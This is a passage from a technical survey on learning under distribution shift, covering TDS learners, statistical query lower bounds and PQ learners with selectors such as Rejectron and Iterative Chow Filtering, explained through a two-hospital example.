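The choice of dividing line trades off A's labels against B's moments. The next table shows the smallest threshold that moments of each degree can handle when d = 100 and the error at B is limited to 1%. For every threshold below that, the learner has to recover the direction from A's labels.

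| Degree of moments | Smallest threshold | Frequency of the rare label there | Averages B must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 5,151 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 1 in 63,000 | 4.6 million |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,800 | 1.7 billion |

The first row describes a simpler version from Stavropoulos's poster, which separates the two cases at τ = 1/√ε and checks only second moments. Its running time is polynomial in d but exponential in 1/ε, because the number of labels needed to recover a direction grows exponentially with τ². The full algorithm separates the cases at a threshold of order √(log(1/ε)), where exp(τ²) is a power of 1/ε. The first case then takes polynomial time, and checking moments in the second case brings the total to d^(O(log 1/ε)).

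Plain moment matching has an exponent of about 1/ε². Leaving out constants, the exponent at ε = 0.1 is 2.3 here instead of 100, and halving ε adds 0.7 to it instead of quadrupling it. The exponent is smaller because the polynomials no longer have to approximate the jump at a boundary that could be anywhere. The learner has already used the labels to locate any boundary near the origin, so the moments only have to bound the tail beyond a distant one.

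Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) proved in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* that the remaining exponent is close to the best possible for statistical query algorithms. But if each label makes up at least an ε fraction of A's data, only the first case can occur, and polynomial time is enough.

Noise is a more serious problem for the two-case method. Suppose τ = 3 and 0.2% of A's labels are wrong, all of them for the patients furthest out in some direction u. These errors add a vector of length about 0.013 along u to an average whose true length is 0.009, so the estimated normal can be off by more than 45 degrees, however many labels A collects. For general halfspaces with noise, Klivans and colleagues use plain moment matching instead.

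## For which problems is a certificate out of reach?

For some concept classes, no TDS learner can be fast, even if the labels contain no noise and A's patients follow a known, simple distribution. The proofs all pair a rule that A's data almost never reveal with a population at B for which that rule matters a lot.

### A secret list of records

Suppose a record consists of d yes-or-no entries, one per symptom, and A's patients are spread evenly over all 2^d possible records. The rule is monotone, so an extra symptom never changes "treat" to "do not treat". Klivans and colleagues proved that when the error and failure probability are both 0.1, every TDS learner for monotone functions needs 2^(0.04d) labeled records from A or that many unlabeled records from B, once d is large enough. With 1,000 symptoms, that is about 10^12 records. Unlimited computing time would not help, because the bound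 is on the number of records.

The proof compares two worlds:

- In the first, B's patients are also spread evenly over all records, and the right decision is never to treat anyone.
- In the second, B's patients all come from a secret list of M = 2^(0.1d) records, drawn at random. The right decision is to treat anyone who has all the symptoms of at least one record on the list.

The rule in the second world is monotone and treats every patient at B. A TDS learner would have to behave differently in the two worlds. In the first, it must accept the test set and answer −1 for at least 90% of B's patients. In the second, it must either reject the test set or answer +1 for at least 90% of them.

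But the data look almost the same in both worlds. Suppose d = 1,000 and we have N = 2^40 records from each hospital. In the second world, a patient at A gets the label +1 only if they have every symptom of some listed record. For a random patient and a random listed record, the probability that the record has a given symptom and the patient doesn't is 1/4. The patient therefore has every symptom on the record with probability (3/4)^1000, or about 10^(−125). There are about 10^42 pairs of a patient at A and a listed record, so the probability that A's data contain even one +1 is only about 10^(−83).

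B's records don't help either. Draws from the secret list look like fresh random records unless some listed record is drawn twice, and the probability of that is at most N²/M = 2^(−20), about one in a million. The learner therefore behaves almost the same way in both worlds, so it must fail in one of them.

The constant 0.04 can be improved. With a longer list, M = 2^(0.27d), the same argument gives an exponent of 0.13d, or about 10^39 records at d = 1,000. The stated bound, with the constant 0.04, is weak for short records and is only 16 records at d = 100.

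An ordinary learner succeeds in the second world, because a classifier that never treats anyone is right about almost all of A's patients. The learner's running time is 2 to a power of about √d. At d = 10,000, that is roughly 2^100 (ignoring constants and logarithms), compared with 2^400 for the TDS bound.

The secret list comes from Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's lower bound for testable learning. In that proof, the list also supplies the training patients, and their labels look random. Some monotone function fits those labels perfectly, but Gollakota and colleagues point out that the learner's output beats random guessing only by an amount exponentially small in d. In the TDS version, A's labels are almost certainly all −1, so the difficulty comes only from the shift.

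### A ball with spikes

Klivans and colleagues prove the same bound for convex sets with Gaussian training data. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian records are about equally far from the origin. When each record has 1,000 entries, more than 99% of records are between 29 and 34 units away.

In the first world, B's patients are Gaussian and the convex set is the ball inside this shell, so almost every label is −1. In the second, B's patients come from a secret list of Gaussian points, and the set is the smallest convex set that contains the ball and the listed points in the shell. Random points in high dimensions are so far apart that this set consists only of the ball and a separate spike from the ball to each of those points. A new patient at A practically never lands in a spike, while nearly all of B's patients are at the tips.

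The estimates in this proof apply only when d is at least in the hundreds of thousands. A sharper estimate of the distance between two Gaussian points would lower this threshold to a few thousand.

### Data with one hidden direction

Halfspaces do not need this many samples. With unlimited computing time, the discrepancy-based learner can certify a test set for them using a reasonable number, so any obstacle must be computational. Nobody knows how to prove strong lower bounds on the running time of all algorithms for such problems, so theorists often prove them for statistical query (SQ) algorithms.

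An SQ algorithm works only from averages, not individual records. It chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives the function's average, with an error of up to some *tolerance* φ. Estimating an average to within φ takes about 1/φ² records, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million records. Gradient descent and moment methods fit this description, as do the tests described so far, which count records in a region or average products of coordinates.

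The lower bounds start from *non-Gaussian component analysis*, the problem of deciding whether data are entirely Gaussian or Gaussian except along one hidden direction v. In the second case, the coordinate v·x follows some other distribution, and the part of x perpendicular to v is standard Gaussian and independent of v·x.

For example, suppose v·x follows the earlier three-point distribution on −√3, 0 and √3. Two-thirds of the records then lie exactly on the hyperplane v·x = 0, where a Gaussian record lands with probability 0. But every moment of the data up to degree 5 still equals the corresponding Gaussian moment, whatever v is.

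Higher moments reveal the difference, but only when measured in nearly the right direction, v. Along v, the sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. Along another unit vector u, it differs from 15 by 6·(u·v)^6. In 100 dimensions, u·v is typically about 0.1 for a random u, so the difference is 0.000006, and detecting it would take roughly 3 × 10^14 records. There are also far too many directions to try them all.

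*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) turns this observation into a theorem about all SQ algorithms. In the special case that Klivans and colleagues use in their paper on intersections of halfspaces, the hidden coordinate matches the Gaussian moments up to degree k. An SQ algorithm then needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of at most k^(10k)·d^(−0.1k) to detect a random hidden direction. For fixed k, that tolerance corresponds to a number of records that grows at least as fast as d^(0.2k).

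### Turning a TDS learner into a detector

A TDS learner for general halfspaces can detect some of these hidden directions. Suppose the learner uses m labeled records and has accuracy ε. We want to know whether an unknown distribution is Gaussian or has a *heavy tail* in some direction v. A heavy tail here means that v·x exceeds some threshold τ with probability at least 10ε, although a Gaussian record would exceed it with probability at most 1/(100m). The detector works as follows:

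1. Draw m Gaussian records and label all of them −1.
2. Run the TDS learner with these as A's data and the unknown distribution as B's.
3. If the learner rejects, answer "not Gaussian".
4. If it accepts, estimate how often its classifier outputs +1 on the unknown distribution. Answer "not Gaussian" if the estimate is above 4ε, and "Gaussian" otherwise.

If the unknown distribution is Gaussian, the all-negative labels are consistent with a halfspace whose boundary is extremely far away. The learner must then accept with high probability, and its classifier can output +1 on at most about a 2ε fraction of the records.

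If there is a heavy tail along v, the labels are also consistent with the halfspace v·x ≥ τ, because with probability at least 99% none of the m Gaussian records reaches τ. The learner's guarantee therefore applies to this halfspace too, so the learner must either reject or output a classifier that errs on at most ε of the unknown distribution. At least 10ε of that distribution is on the positive side, so the classifier outputs +1 on at least 9ε of it, which step 4 detects.

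An efficient SQ learner would thus give an efficient SQ detector. To rule that out, Klivans and colleagues need a distribution that has a heavy tail but matches many Gaussian moments. They take a Gaussian, cut out a thin slice next to 0 that holds probability 13ε, and move it to t = log(1/ε). This changes the i-th moment by at most about 13ε·t^i, which is tiny as long as i is well below log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε). They then replace the result with a finite set of points and use linear programming to show that small changes to the probabilities make the moments match exactly. The points at t or beyond still have a total probability of more than 10ε. For ε = 10^(−8), t is about 18, and a Gaussian exceeds it with probability about 10^(−75).

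The resulting theorem sets d = ε^(−1/4). The learner may use up to d^(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε)) training examples in any way, but it can access the test distribution only through statistical queries. Unless it makes exponentially many queries, it needs a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))) or smaller. Apart from the log log factor, this matches the exponent of the two-case algorithm for general halfspaces.

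The condition on d is restrictive. For records with 100 entries, it means an error of one in 100 million. The constants are also very loose, since the construction can't match even one moment unless ε is below about 10^(−281). The theorem therefore shows how the difficulty grows but gives no useful number for any real hospital.

### Two halfspaces

An intersection of two halfspaces labels a record +1 only if both halfspaces do. Klivans and colleagues prove that intersections can be hard in two cases where a single halfspace is easy.

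A single homogeneous halfspace labels half of all Gaussian records +1, so A always learns something about its direction. Two homogeneous halfspaces with almost opposite normals overlap only in a thin wedge. A wedge with an angle of a millionth of a degree contains one Gaussian record in 360 million, so A probably sees only −1 labels. Suppose B's data have a hidden direction v, as in the three-point example, and many records lie exactly on the hyperplane v·x = 0. A thin wedge around the correct half of this hyperplane contains at least half of those records. A TDS learner would therefore detect that many records lie on a hidden hyperplane, and detecting this is also hard for SQ algorithms.

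The larger the share of records on the hyperplane, the fewer moments can match. The three-point distribution puts 67% of the records there and matches moments up to degree 5. A similar five-point distribution puts 53% there and matches up to degree 9. If only 10% of the records have to be on the hyperplane, moments can match past degree 300. The lower bound for two homogeneous halfspaces is therefore d to a power that grows without limit as ε shrinks, which rules out SQ algorithms that are polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

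This example depends on one label being extremely rare at A. If each label makes up at least an ε share there, a known algorithm handles intersections of a constant number of homogeneous halfspaces in polynomial time. It uses A's labels to find the few relevant directions, lists the intersections that fit A's data, and rejects if any two of them disagree on many of B's records.

Balanced labels are not enough for general halfspaces. Suppose one halfspace passes through the origin with a random normal u, and the other excludes only records far out along a hidden direction v. A's labels then depend only on u, and about half are +1. Running the learner twice, once with u and once with −u, shows whether B has many records beyond the second halfspace's boundary. If B's data are Gaussian, the classifier outputs +1 about half the time in both runs. If at least 10ε of B's records are beyond that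 boundary, their correct label is −1 in both runs. The two shares of +1 then add up to at most 1 − 8ε, so at least one is at most 1/2 − 4ε.

The table leaves out constants and, in entries with "about", logarithmic factors.

| Concept class | Share of the rarer label at A | Known algorithm | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One homogeneous halfspace | always 1/2 | polynomial | none |
| One general halfspace | any | d^(log 1/ε) | d^(about log 1/ε) |
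| Two homogeneous halfspaces | any | d^(about 1/ε²) | power of d grows as ε shrinks |
| Two homogeneous halfspaces | at least ε | polynomial | none |
| Two general halfspaces | at least 1/3 | d^(log 1/ε), with a further condition | d^(about log 1/ε) |

The extra condition in the last row makes it easier to find the relevant directions from A's labels. The hard examples satisfy this condition, so the upper and lower bounds match in that row too. For two homogeneous halfspaces with a rare label, the best running time is unknown.

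### What an SQ bound does not rule out

An algorithm that works with individual records can sometimes be far faster than any SQ algorithm. The classic example is learning parity functions, which check whether an odd number of certain entries are "yes". SQ algorithms need exponential time to learn them under the uniform distribution, but linear algebra does it quickly.

The same linear algebra gives a certificate. With "yes" written as 1 and "no" as 0, records can be added entry by entry, where 1 + 1 = 0. If a new record is a sum of training records, its label must be the sum of their labels. B can count the records in its test set that are not such sums and reject if there are too many. With 100 entries and 10,000 training records, on average at most 1% of new patients from A's distribution have records that are not such sums, so the test accepts when nothing has shifted. The argument works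 for any training distribution.

Outside the SQ model, the evidence that hidden directions are hard to find is mixed. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) extends the hardness result to a powerful family of algorithms based on convex optimization. But it also cites work that applies lattice basis reduction, a technique for finding whole-number relations between vectors, to the problem. Such methods can find v quickly if v·x takes only a few evenly spaced values, as in the three-point example, and the data are nearly exact. They do not work for every hidden distribution, and rounding or noise can make them fail.

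### Lower bounds with noisy labels

With noisy labels, the known TDS learners for general halfspaces take time d to a power of about 1/ε². Agnostic learning needs the same exponent in the SQ model, but that lower bound doesn't carry over to TDS learning, as Stavropoulos (2026) explains in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The standard guarantee for an efficient TDS learner is λ + opt_train + ε. If both hospitals have the same patients and the same labels, λ is twice opt_train, so the guarantee becomes 3·opt_train + ε. Without shift, polynomial-time learners for halfspaces can already reach an error of 1.1·opt_train + ε. If the best halfspace errs on 5% of patients, the hardness result applies to learners that reach 5% + ε, while a TDS learner only has to certify 15% + ε. For this guarantee, the only known lower bound is the noise-free one, with an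 exponent of about log(1/ε).

Stavropoulos proposes a stricter condition for acceptance, called *shift multiaccuracy*. For every function f in the class, the share of B's patients on whom the classifier h disagrees with f may exceed f's error at A by at most ε:

P_test[h ≠ f] ≤ err(f; training) + ε.

If we apply this to f*, the function with the smallest joint error, and add f*'s error at B, we get err(h; test) ≤ λ + ε. This bound no longer includes the extra term opt_train, and it multiplies λ by 1, which the earlier lower bound showed to be the best possible factor.

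When there is no shift, a learner that meets this condition can be turned into an agnostic learner, so the known lower bounds for agnostic learning apply. For halfspaces with Gaussian training data, they imply that SQ algorithms need time d^(Ω(1/ε)). The existing algorithms also meet the new condition, but their running time has an exponent of 1/ε², compared with 1/ε in the lower bound.

### Comparison with ordinary learning

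TDS learning is always at least as hard as PAC learning, since B's patients may be just like A's. The next table compares the running times of both with those of agnostic learning, again leaving out constants and minor factors. The training distribution is fixed: Gaussian for halfspaces and convex sets, and uniform for the other two classes.

| Concept class | PAC learning | TDS learning without noise | Agnostic learning |
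|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | polynomial | polynomial | believed to be nearly 2^d |
| General halfspaces | polynomial | d^(log 1/ε) | d^(1/ε²) |
| Monotone functions | 2^(√d) | at least 2^(0.04d) | 2^(√d) |
| Convex sets | 2^(√d) | at least 2^(0.04d) | 2^(√d) |

Parities and halfspaces are harder to learn agnostically because of the noise. If 1% of A's labels are wrong, the sum of 100 labels is right only 57% of the time, so the linear algebra used to learn parities fails. Without noise, the labels follow a rule with a few parameters. They either determine those parameters or, for a halfspace with a distant boundary, leave only a tail to check in B.

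Monotone functions and convex sets have no such short description. A rule can have exponentially many exceptions that almost never occur among A's patients but may make up all of B's patients.

This comparison depends on fixing the training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if the training distribution can be arbitrary, TDS learning is never harder than agnostic learning, though even halfspaces are then difficult to learn.

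## Can a learner reject single points instead of the whole test set?

A TDS learner has to accept or reject all of B's patients together. Suppose 98% of them resemble A's patients and the other 2% are very different from any A has seen. A moment test will probably reject all of them, although B would rather have a classifier that declines to predict only for the unusual 2%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues defined such a learner in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), before TDS learning existed. It is called a *PQ learner*, after their symbols for the training (P) and test (Q) marginals.

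### What a PQ learner promises

A PQ learner outputs a classifier h and a *selector*, which decides for each patient whether to use h's prediction. In the noise-free case, both of these conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *Accuracy*: the probability that the selector accepts a patient from B and h is wrong about that patient is at most ε.
- *Rejection rate*: the probability that the selector rejects a patient from A is at most η.

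The 2020 definition allows any training marginal and limits the sum of the two probabilities. Later papers fix the training marginal and limit each probability separately.

The accuracy condition counts errors as a share of all of B's patients, including the rejected ones. If the selector accepts only one B patient in ten and ε is 2%, as many as a fifth of the accepted patients can get a wrong prediction.

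The selector limits rejections at A, even though B is the hospital that needs predictions, because no fixed limit could work at B, whose patients may all be unlike A's. The limit at A still restricts how many B patients who resemble A's are rejected. The rejection rate at B is at most η plus the total variation distance between the marginals. A second bound is often more useful. Rejected patients of kinds that are at most Λ times as common at B as at A make up at most a share Λη of B's population.

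For example, suppose A's records are single numbers spread evenly over [−1, 1] and B's are spread evenly over [0, 1]. The total variation distance is 1/2, so with η = 1% the first bound allows a good selector to reject up to 51% of B's patients. But every value in B's range is only twice as common at B as at A, so the second bound limits rejections to 2%, even though the two marginals are far apart.

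Neither condition controls which patients the selector rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it can reject mostly patients from groups that are underrepresented in the training data. In that case, they consider collecting more varied training data the better remedy.

### Why the selector needs B's records

Many older methods let a classifier abstain, but they use only the training data to decide when it should. Such methods cannot give a guarantee for arbitrary test distributions, even for intervals on a line.

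Suppose the right rule treats patients whose age lies in some unknown interval, and all 10,000 of A's labels are −1. If A records ages finely enough that no two coincide, the interval must lie inside one of the 10,001 gaps between neighboring ages, counting the two ends, but A's data don't show which one. If the selector accepts patients in any one of these gaps, B's patients could all be in that gap and all need treatment.

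With 10,000 records from B, the learner can reject every gap that contains more than 100 of them and predict −1 elsewhere. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors on these records, or 1%. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 records, and even the 99 widest together hold only about 6% of A's patients.

### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to other concept classes with an algorithm called Rejectron. It takes n labeled records from A and n unlabeled records from B, and assumes labels without noise:

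1. Find a function h in the class that fits A's labels.
2. Search the class for a function c that agrees with h on A's records but disagrees with it on as many of B's remaining records as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers at most a share ε of B's sample, stop.
4. Otherwise reject every point where c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The selector accepts a new patient only if h and all the functions found in step 2 agree on that patient.

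The true rule f* is a candidate in step 2 because it agrees with h on all of A's records. So when the search stops, the accepted records on which f* and h disagree make up at most a share ε of B's sample. Each round removes more than a share ε of the sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

The algorithm never rejects A's training records. It may reject some of A's future patients, but the rejected region is built from at most about 1/ε functions. If a region that simple contains none of the n training records, it probably contains few other patients from A. The fraction of A's patients in it is at most of order V/(nε), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For general halfspaces, V is d + 1.

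A smaller ε means more rejections. The limits on rejections and errors are both of order √(V/n) when ε is about that size. For general halfspaces with 100 entries per record, one million records from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the theorem limits rejections at A to 11% and errors at B to 22%. Lowering these limits to 1% and 2% takes about 160 million records from each hospital.

The constants are probably loose, but the square root is unavoidable for some classes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for these classes the expected sum of errors and rejections is at least a constant times √(V/n), however many unlabeled records B supplies. PQ learning can therefore require on the order of V/ε² labels, while ordinary noise-free learning needs about V/ε. Ignoring constants, with V = 101 and ε = 1%, that is about a million labels instead of ten thousand.

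### An adversary and some handwritten letters

The argument about errors does not depend on how B's records were produced, so Goldwasser and colleagues also consider an adversary who knows h and can replace any number of B's records with anything. Rejectron still errs on at most a fraction ε of the resulting records, and it rejects few of the records the adversary left unchanged.

Their 2020 experiments, now mainly of historical interest, trained a random forest and a small neural network on 56,000 images to recognize eight lowercase letters. On ordinary letters, the forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the network 1.3%. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lowercase letters. In one set, the other half were capital letters. For the other set, the researchers took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing a single pixel in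 each.

The experiments used a simplified version of *URejectron*, a variant of Rejectron that chooses what to reject without using labels. It trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, then rejected the test images that this classifier could clearly distinguish from training images. On both test sets, with a suitable cutoff, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted.

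SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, did well on the capitals, rejecting 46% of that test set with an error rate of 0.8%. On the set with copied images, it rejected 24% with a reported error rate of 77%. That rate is higher than seems possible when half the set is ordinary letters, so it may refer to a different mix of images. A method that doesn't use the test set can't detect that someone has copied one misclassified image into it thousands of times.

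### With noise, errors and rejections grow like a square root

Suppose the best function in the class is wrong about a small share ν of patients at each hospital. For some classes, the learner's errors and rejections then have to be of order √ν rather than ν.

Here is an example with ν = 1%. Ten groups of patients each make up 1% of A's population, and the patients within a group have identical records. All of A's labels are −1. At B, each of these groups makes up 10% of the patients, and exactly one group needs treatment. The class consists of the rule that treats nobody and, for each group, the rule that treats only that group. The correct rule for B is wrong on 1% of A's patients.

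The data don't show which group needs treatment. A learner that accepts all ten groups and treats nobody errs on 10% of B's patients, while one that rejects all ten rejects 10% of A's. If it rejects five, it rejects 5% of A's patients and errs on 5% of B's on average. The rejection rate on A and the error rate on B always sum to 10%, or √ν, and treating some of the groups on a guess only increases the sum.

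Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of √(ν/8) for every ν up to 1/2, using a class of VC dimension 1. If the learner knows ν, a version of Rejectron achieves a bound of the same order, but with large constants. At ν = 1%, even with unlimited data, it is guaranteed only to misclassify at most 30% of B's patients and reject at most 57% of A's.

Massart noise, where each label is wrong independently with probability below 1/2, is less harmful if only A's labels contain it. A can use a much larger sample to learn a classifier good enough to correct the labels of n other records, then run Rejectron on those records. The larger sample must be of order V·n²/δ².

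### The cost of searching the class

Rejectron's running time depends on how quickly it can search the class. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns the function in the class with the fewest errors on any labeled data set. To carry out step 2, they build an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each of A's records, given h's label, and one copy of each of B's remaining records, given the opposite label. A function that disagrees with h on any of A's records makes at least n + 1 errors, which is more than h makes, so the oracle returns the function needed for step 2. With 1,000 records from each hospital, the artificial data set has about a million entries.

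The oracle has to solve agnostic learning on arbitrary data, which is NP-hard for halfspaces even approximately. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) report in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that all earlier PQ algorithms depended on intractable oracles of this kind, and that these algorithms took time exponential in a power of d even for halfspaces with Gaussian training data.

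### Removing outliers with polynomials

Goel and colleagues gave the first PQ learners that run in time polynomial in d for fixed ε and η. Like the TDS learners, these PQ learners assume a known, well-behaved training marginal.

For noise-free homogeneous halfspaces, the counting test can be turned into a selector that rejects the records whose label could change when v̂ tilts slightly, rather than counting them. If the tilt angle is small enough, the selector rejects few of A's patients, and every prediction it accepts at B is correct. It doesn't need B's records, because A's labels already determine the boundary closely enough.

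Most classes require a selector that does use B's records. Goel and colleagues build one with the following procedure, where R is a number of order 1/η:

1. Consider all polynomials p of degree at most k whose average square over A's records is at most 1. Remove any record from B on which one of them takes an extreme value.
2. Find the polynomial p whose average square over B's remaining records is largest.
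3. If that average is at most a constant times R, stop.
4. Otherwise find a cutoff τ such that records with p(x)² > τ are at least R times as common among B's remaining records (as a share of B's original sample) as they are at A. Remove these records and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The selector rejects a new patient if any of the removal rules applies.

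A cutoff always exists in step 4. The average of p² is the area under the curve that plots, for each τ, the share of records with p² > τ. If B's curve were below R times A's at every τ, B's average would also be below R times A's, and the procedure would have stopped.

For example, suppose each of A's records is a single number x from a standard Gaussian distribution. At B, 98% of patients follow the same distribution and the other 2% have x = 30 or x = −30. The average of x² is 1 at A but 19 at B. With R = 10 and the polynomial p(x) = x, the lowest suitable cutoff is |x| = 3.06. The procedure removes 2.2% of B's patients, including all those at ±30, and only 0.22% of A's patients lie beyond the cutoff. The average of x² over B's remaining patients is below 1, so this polynomial leads to no further removals.

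The same argument works for any fraction of outliers. Each removal in step 4 takes at least R times as large a share of patients from B as from A. B can lose at most 100% of its patients, so these removals take at most 1/R of A's patients, even if every patient at B is an outlier. Earlier outlier-removal methods assumed that outliers were a limited fraction of the data. Their bounds on the remaining polynomials also grew with the degree, but the new bound does not.

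### Why squares need L2 sandwiching

As in the moment-matching TDS learner, A fits a polynomial p̂ to its labels by least squares and uses the sign of p̂ as the classifier. The earlier proof used matching moments to show that certain averages of squared polynomials were nearly equal at A and B. But an upper bound on the averages at B is enough, and outlier removal provides one. For some constant C, the average square of every polynomial of degree at most k over B's accepted patients is at most C/η times its average square at A.

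Let p_down and p_up be sandwiching polynomials for f*, the function with the smallest joint error. As in the earlier proof, the averages of (p_up − p_down)² and (p_down − p̂)² over B's accepted patients bound how often sign(p̂) disagrees with f* on those patients. Both are averages of squared polynomials, so the bound from outlier removal applies to them.

At A, L2 sandwiching makes the first average small, which L1 sandwiching alone would not guarantee. The second average is again small up to a term of order λ, so the error is O(λ/η) + ε.

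The sandwiching polynomials must be accurate to about εη, because the limit can magnify their error by a factor of order 1/η. If η = ε, the exponent of d for halfspaces rises from about 1/ε² in TDS learning to about 1/ε⁴, or from 100 to 10,000 at ε = 0.1. For noise-free general halfspaces, Goel and colleagues avoid this increase. When one label is very rare at A, they output a constant classifier and use outlier removal instead of the moment test. The exponent stays at order log(1/ε), as in the corresponding TDS learner.

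### Weighting the polynomials by the classifier

In TDS learning, the Chow test replaced L2 sandwiching with L1 sandwiching by also comparing averages of f̂(x) times products of coordinates, where f̂ is A's classifier. A selector can't simply enforce the same test. In the example with A on [−1, 1] and B on [0, 1], if f̂ assigns treatment to everyone with x ≥ 0, it does so for half of A's patients but all of B's. To make these shares match, the selector would have to reject about half of B's patients, but it is allowed to reject only a few.

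*Iterative Chow Filtering*, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced in May 2026, requires only that certain averages at B be at most R times as large as at A. Labels are 1 (treat) and 0 (do not treat). The *treated average* of a polynomial p is the average of f̂(x)·p(x) over all patients, so untreated patients count as 0. The *untreated average* is the average of (1 − f̂(x))·p(x). In the example, every B record is twice as common at B as at A, so R = 2 is enough for every polynomial that is never negative. The selector can therefore accept everyone.

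The *multiplicative transfer lemma* turns this condition into an error bound. Let p_down and p_up be L1 sandwiching polynomials for f*.

1. The rate at which f̂ and f* disagree is the treated average of 1 − f* plus the untreated average of f*.
2. Since f* lies between the two polynomials, this is at most the treated average of 1 − p_down plus the untreated average of p_up. Neither polynomial is ever negative.
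3. Over B's accepted patients, these two averages are at most R times their values at A, plus a small error.
4. At A, replacing the polynomials with f* again changes each average by at most the average gap between p_up and p_down, which is small.

The rate of disagreement on accepted patients at B is therefore at most about R times the rate at A. The triangle inequality then gives

P_test[f̂ is wrong and the selector accepts] ≤ λ_test + R·(λ_train + err(f̂; training)) + ε,

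where λ_train and λ_test are f*'s errors at the two hospitals.

The proof never squares the gap, so L1 sandwiching is enough. The weights are still essential, because the average of p_up over all of A's patients is about the share that f* treats. If that share is one half, multiplying it by R gives a useless bound. But the average over untreated patients is small, because f̂ rarely fails to treat a patient at A whom f* would treat.

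To find the selector, the algorithm looks for a polynomial p such that |p(x)| has a very small treated average at A but a treated average above ε over B's remaining patients. If it finds one, it removes the treated patients with |p(x)| > τ, choosing the cutoff τ so that these patients are at least R times as common in B's remaining sample as at A. It does the same for untreated patients and stops when no such polynomial is left. The search is a convex optimization problem. By the earlier accounting, the rejection rate at A is again at most about 1/R.

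### A smaller error and faster algorithms

If R is about 1/η and A uses an agnostic learner, the certified error is

λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + ε.

The O(λ/η) bound of Goel and colleagues has the same form but a large constant. Multiplying the factors in their proof gives a constant of roughly 25,000, which a more careful proof would surely reduce. In the new bound, if the best function errs on 0.1% of patients at each hospital and η = 5%, the certified error is 4.1% + ε. If the function errs on 1% of patients, the certified error is 41% + ε, so low noise is still important.

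The example with ten groups shows that this bound can't be improved much in general. In that example, λ_train is 1% and both λ_test and opt_train are 0, so the bound is 10.1% + ε if η = 9.9%. A selector with that rejection rate has to accept at least one group. If that group is the one that needs treatment, a classifier that treats nobody errs on 10% of B's patients.

L1 sandwiching also speeds up PQ learning for several classes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list these running times for constant error and rejection rate. The earlier bounds were the best known, even for data without noise.

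| Concept class | Training inputs | Iterative Chow Filtering | Best earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial threshold functions | uniform ±1 entries | polynomial in d | 2^O(d) |
| Constant-degree polynomial threshold functions | standard Gaussian | polynomial in d | 2^poly(d) |
| Any function of a constant number of halfspaces | isotropic log-concave | polynomial in d | none |
| DNF formulas of size s | uniform ±1 entries | d^O(log² s) | d^(about √s) |
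| Circuits of size s and depth t | uniform ±1 entries | d^((log s)^O(t)) | d^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only |

A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "treat if the patient has fever and vomiting, or rebound pain and a high white cell count." No subexponential PQ algorithm for DNF formulas existed before. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, like the classic PAC learning algorithm for constant-depth circuits, so rejecting single points adds little to the growth of the running time for DNF formulas. The result in the third row is possible partly because the new proof, unlike the earlier one, doesn't need a limit on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials.

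"Polynomial in d" can still mean an enormous exponent. For degree-2 polynomial threshold functions in the first row, it is about 1/(εη)⁹, or 10^18 when ε and η are both 10%. For circuits, the exponent grows only with log(1/(εη)). For a single halfspace with η = ε, the exponent is still about 1/ε⁴, so the improvement there is in the error bound. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

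## Is rejecting points harder than rejecting test sets?

A PQ learner decides patient by patient whether to predict, while a TDS learner gives one verdict on all of hospital B's patients. The PQ learner's job looks harder, and it is certainly no easier, because anyone who has a PQ learner can build a TDS learner from it. In their first paper on TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues do this by counting rejections:

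1. Run the PQ learner on A's labeled records and part of B's records, with limits of ε/4 on both the error and the rejection rate.
2. Apply its selector to the rest of B's records.
3. If the selector rejects more than ε/3 of them, reject the whole test set. Otherwise accept, and use the classifier for every patient at B.

With ε = 12%, the limits are 3% and the cutoff is 4%. If B's patients are just like A's, the selector rejects at most 3% of them, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 23,000 records are enough to keep the observed share below 4% with probability 99%. If the test accepts, the proof allows for the true share of rejected patients to be as high as 8%. Even if the classifier is wrong about all of those, its error is at most 8% + 3% = 11%. The construction doesn't change either distribution, so it also works when the training marginal is fixed, for example as a Gaussian.

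In 2026 Klivans and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds for *distribution-free* learners, which have to work for every training distribution. This had seemed much less likely, since a rejection from a TDS learner doesn't indicate which patients caused it. The result also shows how hard distribution-free TDS learning is, because an earlier paper had worked out how hard PQ learning is.

### Reliable agnostic learning

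*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that distribution-free PQ learning is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as *reliable agnostic learning*, a problem that involves no shift. In reliable agnostic learning, the labeled examples can come from any distribution, and no function in the class has to fit them. If label 1 means treat and label 0 means do not treat, a false positive is a patient with label 0 whom the classifier treats, and a false negative is a patient with label 1 whom it doesn't.

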